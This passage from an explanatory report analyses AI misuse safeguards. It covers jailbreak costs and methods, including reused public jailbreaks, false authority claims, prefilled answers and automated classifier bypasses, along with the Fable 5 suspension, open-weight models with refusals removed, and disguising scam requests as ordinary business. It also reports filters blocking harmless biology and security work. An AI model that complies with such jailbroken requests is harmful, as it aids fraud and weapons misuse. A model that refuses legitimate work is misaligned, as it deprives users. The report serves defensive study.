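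The difficulty of the search depends partly on what the attacker can learn from failure. If an attacker facing the same three layers could tell which one had blocked a prompt, and could solve them one at a time, keeping each trick that worked, the search would take about 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 attempts on average. An attacker who learned only that the whole attempt had failed would need about 500. OpenAI told the four security companies which stage had blocked each attempt, which is a reason to take their lack of success seriously. AI providers can't keep all such information from customers, though. Anthropic tells people when Fable 5's classifiers have blocked a request, since honest users need to know why a different model has answered.

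The provider can also benefit when a project has many steps, because the attacker's chances of success at each step multiply. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successes, so a jailbreak at one step need not be enough. Sharma and colleagues made a rough model of this using their best participant, who got fully detailed answers to at most six of the ten questions. With a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They offered the model as an illustration, and it probably overstates the protection, because an offender can ask again or find a missing step in a textbook, and a universal jailbreak would remove the obstacle at every step.

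### Finding and repairing holes

There are always more weaknesses to find, so providers depend on finding them before attackers do. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay or invite outsiders to attack their systems. They then reproduce the attacks that work, change the defences and test again. OpenAI also keeps old jailbreaks and reruns them on new models. For its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes, models with some protections removed, and access to its monitors' reasoning, so that testers could find weaknesses faster than a customer could.

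The 2026 classifiers came out of this cycle, since attacks on the earlier version led Anthropic to examine prompts and answers together. A redesign like this can block a whole family of attacks. Many repairs are much narrower, and an attacker may get around them by changing the wording, as Kang and colleagues did in 2023. Each repair may also block a few more harmless requests.

The cycle depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find, and a bounty is attractive only if it competes with what else they could do with them. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000 for the 2025 programme. That is modest compared with what a universal jailbreak could be worth to a well-funded criminal group or a government, and either would be unlikely to report one.

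### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to make one such repair in June 2026 under pressure from the US government. Three days after it released Fable 5 on 9 June, the White House sent it a letter imposing export controls because of the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the letter went out at about 5:30 on a Friday evening and that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. In its statement that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had given only verbal evidence.

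Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the jailbreak amounted to a three-word request to repair some code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and examined the finding, considered the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to people defending software outweighed the risk.

A three-word jailbreak takes little effort to use, so Anthropic's case depends on the jailbreak having been narrow. The company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. It calls these requests the safety margin and maintains that the Amazon method reached only into that margin. Its finding that weaker models could do the same work supports this. But Anthropic itself both set the boundary and judged how far past it the jailbreak went.

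Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The repair took less than three weeks, but the model was offline and the company had strong reasons to fix it quickly. We can't tell from this how long a similar vulnerability would last in normal service, particularly if nobody reported it. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and a provider would need to test many variations to show that it had blocked the underlying approach.

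After the episode, Anthropic wanted an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks justify such a response. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting its severity scale, which considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports about Fable 5. The AI Village, a group that has run public attacks on language models at the DEF CON hacking conference, opposed the government's order. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* nevertheless accepts part of the reasoning behind the order, agreeing that determined attackers can jailbreak guardrails and that guardrails provide limited long-term protection.

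### What honest users pay

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which most customers would never notice. But Sharma and colleagues found that their filters affected harmless chemistry questions more noticeably than ordinary traffic, and people who work in a subject the filters cover may trigger one every day.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company refined the filter. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Students and doctors benefited most. Anthropic acknowledged that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or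 drug development, because the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

OpenAI's results show a similar trade-off. In SecureBio's test, the stronger safeguards on GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards restrict security work more. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. With access through OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the launch that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seemed unrelated to security.

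Programmes for vetted users are probably the best answer, because they provide information about a user's identity and purpose that the text of a request lacks. They help large institutions sooner than students or independent researchers. They also give attackers a new target, since a stolen specialist account has fewer restrictions. OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for.

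Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if real attackers are rare. Suppose ten requests in ten million come from someone trying to build a weapon. A filter that flags 0.05% of traffic will flag 5,000 requests, of which at least 4,990 are innocent. Blocking one answer because of a flag may be acceptable, but closing the account would usually be unfair.

### Ordinary fraud gets less protection

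The strongest results all concern a few subjects in which one successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's classifier papers are about weapons, and OpenAI's two-stage monitor covers biology, chemistry and hacking. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters don't cover most fraud, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether another filter does. A scammer who wants a persuasive email may therefore face little beyond refusal training and account enforcement.

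In Sharma and colleagues' 2025 test of the lighter filters, refusal training alone stopped just 14% of automated jailbreaks. It has improved since. With the production filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra's refusals rose from 21.6% to 94.7% on jailbreak prompts about moderate violence. Better training can therefore protect against misuse even on subjects for which a company has built no special classifier. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles fraud requests more safely than its predecessor when using software tools. But OpenAI's published set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and hacking, and has no category for scams.

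## The case that attackers have other ways to get the same content

Even if one provider built a filter that no prompt could beat, a scammer could still try another company's model, download a model and run it privately, or word the request to look like ordinary business. On this view, one provider's defences do very little to keep attackers from getting harmful content, whether or not a jailbreak always exists.

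Offenders tend to use the cheapest route to output that is good enough. Stronger defences at one company therefore raise an offender's costs only until another route is cheaper. For example, a scammer might pay 9 cents for each jailbroken email when a downloaded model could write an equally good one for 10 cents. If the provider starts closing accounts faster and the price of a jailbroken email rises to 54 cents, the scammer will switch to the downloaded model and pay only one cent more than before. If the downloaded model wrote useless emails, the provider's defences would matter a great deal. The dispute is therefore about how good the alternatives are for each type of crime.

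### Another company's model

Commercial models differ widely in how well their makers protect them. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security therefore depends heavily on the least protected models an offender can reach. It says an offender may give up, settle for something less severe or attract attention before finding a model that can be broken. That sounds plausible, but FAR.AI tested models and didn't follow any offenders, so nobody knows how often each outcome occurs.

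*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes an earlier FAR.AI test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run in May through the official API of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes the model. When the researchers plainly asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, the model refused every request. They then tried three kinds of attack, which had success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain.

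| Kind of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an older model | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first jailbreak, which someone had shared on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on V4-Pro. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

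Struppek and colleagues say low-skill people could carry out these attacks. The testers were professionals, though, and a novice might need much longer to develop the second and third attacks. The public jailbreak is better evidence for the claim, because a novice only has to copy it. DeepSeek could have added a filter to its own API to catch a prompt already in circulation, and it still could. But V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, so DeepSeek can't do anything about the copies people have downloaded.

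Other open-weight models have done badly too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques beat the safeguards on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is in line with FAR.AI's. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports slightly more hopeful results. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, and the paper links the difference partly to how much each developer had prioritised safety.

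Sometimes an offender doesn't need a jailbreak. The non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### A model that nobody supervises

Someone who has a model's weights can also change them so that the model stops refusing. This used to require an expert. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that free software now does it automatically, sometimes in minutes, and quotes a security executive who says a $400 laptop is enough. A laptop that cheap can only run a small model. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, lists more than 6,000 models altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

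The other defences are lost along with refusal training. When the model runs on somebody else's machine, its developer can't filter prompts, review accounts, ban anyone or withdraw the model.

Many people who use open-weight models do so through a hosting company, which runs the model and charges by the token. This is easier than running one privately, but the host can keep records and close accounts. Hosts probably vary a lot in how closely they watch their customers. One host, Fireworks AI, advertises in *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* that the model refused none of 840 security tasks, which appeals to both defenders and attackers of software. An article on Tech Policy Press says that download sites and American cloud companies are subject to US law, so a government could make a dangerous model much harder to get. The article concedes that offshore companies are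 largely out of reach, and a ban would not remove copies that people already have.

### How far behind the alternatives are

Open-weight models are a plausible substitute for closed models because they are months behind, rather than several years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

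That figure applies only to the date it was measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Such figures may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that some developers train on the public questions or on very similar material.

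In hacking, too, the lag appears to be longer than three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch AI in October. The UK's AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is a better measure of the models' relative ability than of their chances against a real company.

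AISI repeated the comparison in December with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The lag has stayed roughly the same, but the models people can download have improved a great deal.

An offender's effective lag may be shorter than any of these estimates, because providers restrict what their newest models will do for ordinary customers. For example, GPT-6 Astra rarely completes exploit-writing tasks for anyone outside OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. An offender who can neither get vetted access nor jailbreak Astra could be better off with a model that is six months behind but refuses nothing.

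### What it costs to run one

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and at one byte each they take up 320 gigabytes. Running the model takes additional memory, so it needs something like a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics chips. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the server costs $20 an hour. If the server writes 1,000 tokens a second when handling many requests at once, it can produce 12,000 emails of 300 tokens each in that hour.

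| Emails per hour | Cost per email on a private server | API fee per email at Fable 5's launch price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 1,000 | 2 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 12,000 | 0.17 cents | 1.5 cents |

The rental price and the speed are assumptions, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The general pattern would still hold, because the server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while an API customer pays only for what they use.

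The API column leaves out the cost of jailbreaks and lost accounts. If these bring the full cost of a jailbroken email to 9 cents, the private server is cheaper for anyone who sends more than about 220 emails an hour. At 54 cents, the threshold drops to about 37. Faster bans can therefore drive scammers away from an API while scams are still profitable, by making the API more expensive than a rented server.

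The largest models cost more to run. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes, which requires three of these servers. Setting that up also takes some technical skill, though one skilled person could do it and sell access to others.

Paying by the token is usually a better deal than using a private server, which is worth its extra cost mainly to people who don't want a hosting company to see their prompts. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but V4-Pro got less far.

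At the other extreme, a small model on a home computer costs almost nothing to run. If the computer draws 300 watts and writes 20 tokens a second, a 300-token email takes 15 seconds. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about a fortieth of a cent.

### Requests that look like ordinary business

An offender can also use the best-defended provider and make only requests that look innocent. In 2023, scam requests got through OpenAI's filters without any disguise. A stricter provider might block a request for "a scam email", but a scammer can instead ask for a polite notice that a parcel is waiting and a small delivery fee is due, which real couriers also send. The scammer then adds a false link, which no filter on the model could detect because it is added after the text is generated.

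Much of what a fraud operation needs looks just as innocent, including translations, customer-service scripts, a payment page and a spreadsheet of contacts. Some hacking requests also look innocent, and one of them, a request to repair code, led to Fable 5's suspension. The method is much less useful for weapons, because very few honest customers need step-by-step help making a pathogen more dangerous.

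An innocent-looking request also gives the offender less help. Someone who hides the purpose can't ask the model which victims to choose or how to answer one who becomes suspicious. Experienced fraudsters already know these things, so this mostly hinders beginners. A new account that generates 50,000 parcel notices may also look strange, even if each notice looks normal.

Jailbreak tests rarely cover this route, because testers choose requests that a model should refuse. A provider could therefore cut its attack success rate to nearly zero while its model still wrote parcel notices for scammers.

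### Which crimes need the newest models

For scam emails, the argument from alternatives is very strong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year or less. If that still holds, a good home computer can now run something comparable to the best models of late 2025. Kang and colleagues had already got usable phishing emails from OpenAI's models in early 2023. An offender who wants convincing text in bulk therefore has little reason, other than convenience, to try to get past the defences of a well-defended API.

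Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, observes that attackers avoid extra work unless something forces them. Refusals may therefore stop a few lazy or casual offenders, even when a free substitute would take them an hour's work. Sanabria also finds good evidence that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages and copy websites, but little evidence that they routinely use it to find unknown software flaws, since old flaws still earn them money.

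Breaking into well-protected systems is different, because a few months of progress can decide whether an attack works at all. But open-weight models already do some of this work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of Firefox, the model turned the fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals gain most from private help with many steps of an operation, since no single task is holding most of them back. If so, a model well short of the frontier can still be very useful to them.

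There is less public evidence about biological weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but this doesn't show whether the answers to the other questions were correct. Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, a defence that is harder to remove than refusals. NPR reports early evidence that this reduces harmful biological answers.

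### What a few months are worth

The main counterargument is that the strongest abilities still appear first behind an API, where the provider can restrict them, and defenders can use the delay. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own, only to selected defenders. They had about five months before comparable models reached malicious users, and according to Fasano and colleagues, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time.

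The value of a delay depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Ament and colleagues showed experimentally that a published fix can guide an attacker until users receive it. A delay helps even less against fraud, because no software update stops a person from believing a fraudulent email.

So far, the spread of capable open-weight models hasn't caused the disaster some people expected. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert also notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if the victim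 visits a website the attacker controls. This is a fair point about how much harm to expect, but a couple of months is a short time to judge by, and victims may discover break-ins much later.

Another reply is that a supervised service keeps records. An offender who tries a guarded API first may leave prompts and payment details there before moving on. Saxe cites two of Anthropic's reports on hacking operations that used its models, which the company could write because it could see the traffic. A provider can no longer observe offenders it drives to private models, so a strict refusal policy could reduce misuse on its own service while making the misuse that continues elsewhere harder to investigate.

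### How to tell whether offenders move

If a provider bans 100 scam operations of equal size and 70 continue elsewhere at the same volume, the bans have prevented 30% of the messages, but the provider will record 100 successes. To estimate the true figure, investigators would have to track banned operations, perhaps through reused websites or bank details, and find out what they used next. Police could also check seized computers for downloaded models.

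If, instead, offenders who have tried the free models keep paying for stolen or jailbroken commercial accounts, the free models must be worse in some way that matters to them.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off every user on the same evening, but it is not a clean natural experiment because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the suspension. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models on long, multi-step tasks at about half the running cost, so people had good reason to try it even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

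The number of altered models on Hugging Face doesn't show that attackers use them either, because hobbyists, researchers and people who want pornography also use them. The nearest thing to direct evidence is an exchange that the security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum and NPR reported. One user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. NPR doesn't report whether the first user used the tool.

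## What it costs to find a reusable jailbreak, and what its output is worth

An offender who could use a free model will pay to jailbreak a guarded one only if the jailbreak is cheap or the guarded model's answers are better. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests give the fullest public estimate of the cost, but much less evidence about the quality of the answers. The best evidence on quality comes from two studies that compared models' accuracy with and without a jailbreak.

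### How FAR.AI compared four models

Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models through their APIs: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine several techniques in a single prompt, which makes more than 100 million attacks possible, so the researchers tested a sample of 1,500. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the techniques for the other 500. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's refusals and are often stronger but cost more to run.

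They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, split evenly among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and two outside specialists reviewed each of those. The other half openly state a harmful aim. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly everything. Grok was the most compliant, answering 15 of the 180 technical requests when the researchers asked each one ten times, and none of the openly harmful ones.

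Running every attack on every request would have taken over two million exchanges, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage probably discarded few good attacks, since an attack that works 75% of the time would pass it 97% of the time.

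A language model graded each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many items it covered from a list of harmful details. An answer had to pass on all three. To check the grading, team members labelled 600 answers by hand, and the automated grades matched theirs 89% of the time. The grader wrongly passed only 2.3% of failed attempts, but it missed 23.6% of real successes. It missed a third of the successes in biology and 11.4% of those in hacking.

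If the grader misses 23.6% of successes whatever the attack, an attack that works on 90% of requests will score about 69%, below the 75% needed to pass. In biology, even an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, because hundreds passed in other domains, but FAR.AI's counts are still almost certainly too low.

| Universal jailbreaks found | Random search (1,000 attacks) | Expert-guided (500 attacks) |
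|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations worked in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave attributed much of this gap to common sense about which techniques complement each other. He was surprised that many of the best techniques involve no technical trick and are more like "social engineering a rather credulous individual". If so, someone with no training in machine learning could become good at jailbreaking. But neither method found anything against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

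### Prices by model and domain

Timm and colleagues then estimated the average API fees an attacker with their tools would pay to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
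| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are much lower than the table's because they are simple averages. The team divided everything it spent on each model in the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 for Grok's 63 jailbreaks and $5,000 for Gemini's 18. The table estimates the cost of finding a first jailbreak in a chosen domain and confirming that it is reliable. Its estimates include a longer reliability test, give less weight to attacks that barely pass, and are higher when the working attacks closely resemble one another.

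*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives an average cost of $24 for Grok in hacking alone. A domain's average can be lower than the overall one because a jailbreak that works in four domains counts in all four but only once in the overall total. Suppose a team spends $500 in each of five domains and finds ten jailbreaks, each of which works in the same four domains. The average cost per jailbreak is $50 in each of those four domains and $250 overall.

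The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. By the simple averages, hacking was Grok's cheapest domain, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four in which Grok failed. Many of the hacking jailbreaks may have been variations on one idea or barely passed. FAR.AI's announcement also overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that obtained harmful information in every domain. An attack had to pass in only one domain to count towards the $58 average, and none passed in biology.

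The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with different assumptions about how the attacker tests each candidate, and the typical price for Grok ranged from about $120 to $925. Grok remained the cheapest to jailbreak under every assumption, followed by Gemini.

### Why biology held up

The random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini in every domain except biology. The main reason is probably a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. Timm and colleagues measured how often each company's API rejected a request without a jailbreak before the model wrote anything.

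| Plain requests blocked before the model answered | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Hacking | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Google's early filter blocked almost every biology request and none of the hacking requests. OpenAI's early filter blocked about 1% of the chemical requests, but FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol, so refusal training or a later filter must have stopped the attacks.

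Google and SpaceXAI evidently know how to build such a filter, but they hadn't built one for explosives. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers had started with biology, where they concentrated their voluntary commitments, and that a good safeguard takes about a year of testing and revision. Gleave also thinks it is easier to draw a line in biology than in chemistry. International treaties already list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive part is how to manufacture them, and much of that overlaps with ordinary industry. But this can't excuse the models' failures on requests that openly state a wish to hurt people, which Gleave says were barely harder to jailbreak than the technical ones.

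Grading errors may explain part of the biology result, since the grader missed a third of the real successes in biology. However, the expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so the newer model's biology defences do seem to be better.

### How the estimate works

The formula behind the table assumes that an attacker takes candidate attacks in random order, gives each a short test, and runs a long test only on those that pass. The expected cost is

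c × [8 + p × (103 − 8)] × (1/w) × d

where c is the price of one attempt, p the share of candidates that pass the short test of 8 requests, w the share that pass both tests, and d a correction for near-duplicates. The long test has 103 requests because that is how many it takes to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker attack and a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one.

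Take an invented case in which an attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates pass the short test, and 1 in 50 turns out to be a universal jailbreak. Each candidate needs an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, and the attacker goes through 50 candidates on average. The cost is

$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 = $12.75

before the correction. If the working candidates are alike enough to make d equal to 3, it rises to $38.25.

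Most of the saving comes from the short test. In the same example, an attacker who ran all 103 requests on every candidate would spend $103. FAR.AI estimates that skipping the short test raises the cost of finding a chemical jailbreak for Grok from $102 to $719, and a hacking jailbreak for Gemini from $581 to about $6,200.

The correction for near-duplicates is the most debatable part. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks. That isn't true for someone drawing at random from this pool, because ten working candidates give the same chance of success however similar they are. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of techniques, which may not include the trick all ten depend on. It also gives some idea of how well the jailbreaks would survive a patch, since blocking one trick could stop all ten.

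The formula covers only API fees. FAR.AI had already built the software, written the harmful requests and trained the staff, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to do some of that work. The estimate also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts. But an attacker who can judge the answers doesn't need 103 requests to decide that a jailbreak is good enough. For these reasons, FAR.AI presents the figures as a measure of difficulty, not as market prices.

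The prices also cover only subjects that developers have worked unusually hard on. FAR.AI didn't test fraud. Davies noted that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, and scam emails are probably among the easier ones. A jailbreak for those may therefore cost less than most of the figures in the table, and a scammer may not need one.

### What "more than $14,200" means

An average price per jailbreak can't be calculated from a search that finds none, so Timm and colleagues calculated a statistical lower bound instead. For example, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind work, because at any higher rate at least one would probably have succeeded. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives a lower bound on the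 average price.

The true cost could be far higher, or a universal jailbreak of this kind might not exist. The bound is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. The $14,200 figure mostly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did, so the fact that it applies to both Grok in biology and Fable 5 in all five domains doesn't show that those defences are equally strong.

Most importantly, the bound covers only fixed attacks built from FAR.AI's 67 techniques. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search beat Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in fees and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. The search took months of research to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. The fees are a small fraction of $14,200, but the researchers' salaries must have come to much more.

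For well-defended models, skilled labour is likely to be the main expense. Gleave said FAR.AI's experts need weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the strongest models. At an assumed $100 an hour, two 40-hour weeks would cost $8,000 before any fees. A criminal group could justify that expense if it expected to use the jailbreak many times, but would have less reason to pay if the provider was likely to notice and block the method soon after the group started using it.

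All four companies have released newer models since July or are likely to do so soon, so these prices will go out of date. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results on a different measure, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 to get one chemical answer from Neon and about 71 from Astra. These figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because one successful answer is much easier to get than a method that works on three-quarters of a domain.

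### Detailed answers and correct answers

Even a cheap jailbreak could be a waste of money if the answers are wrong. FAR.AI's grader checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but nobody checked whether they were correct. The people who labelled the 600 answers were experts in jailbreaking, not weapons.

The lists of harmful details also limit what a pass can show. Timm and colleagues made them from answers that a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had given to the same requests, and an answer passed if it covered at least half the items. A pass therefore shows that a guarded model supplied much of what a free model already had. An offender who can download DeepSeek would have no reason to pay for the guarded model's answer unless it was better, and a pass doesn't show that it was.

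Gleave acknowledged part of this problem. For most of the models, FAR.AI had no version without safeguards to compare against, so it couldn't measure how much the jailbreaks had reduced the quality of the answers. He could say only that some answers looked quite capable, and he thought developers should measure this, since they have the unrestricted models.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without producing anything dangerous. They took harmless questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology, and made models refuse them. In some tests they instructed or trained a model to decline the whole subject. In others they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs instead of apples, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. They then jailbroke the model and marked its answers. The jailbreak tax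 is

(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect the result. If a model gets 80% right normally and 60% right when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied widely among the eight jailbreaks tested. The worst cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally got 94% of the school maths problems right, but about 8% under an attack that rewrote the questions. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer was. Two of the attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got past its refusals over 99% of the time, yet jailbreaks of that model reduced its accuracy by as much as 26%.

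The wrong answers could be convincing to someone who couldn't do the calculations. In one example, a jailbroken model worked through a problem in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreaks degraded larger models' answers no less than smaller models' answers. That was reassuring for providers because it suggested that jailbreaks would keep degrading answers as models improved.

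### Newer models lose less

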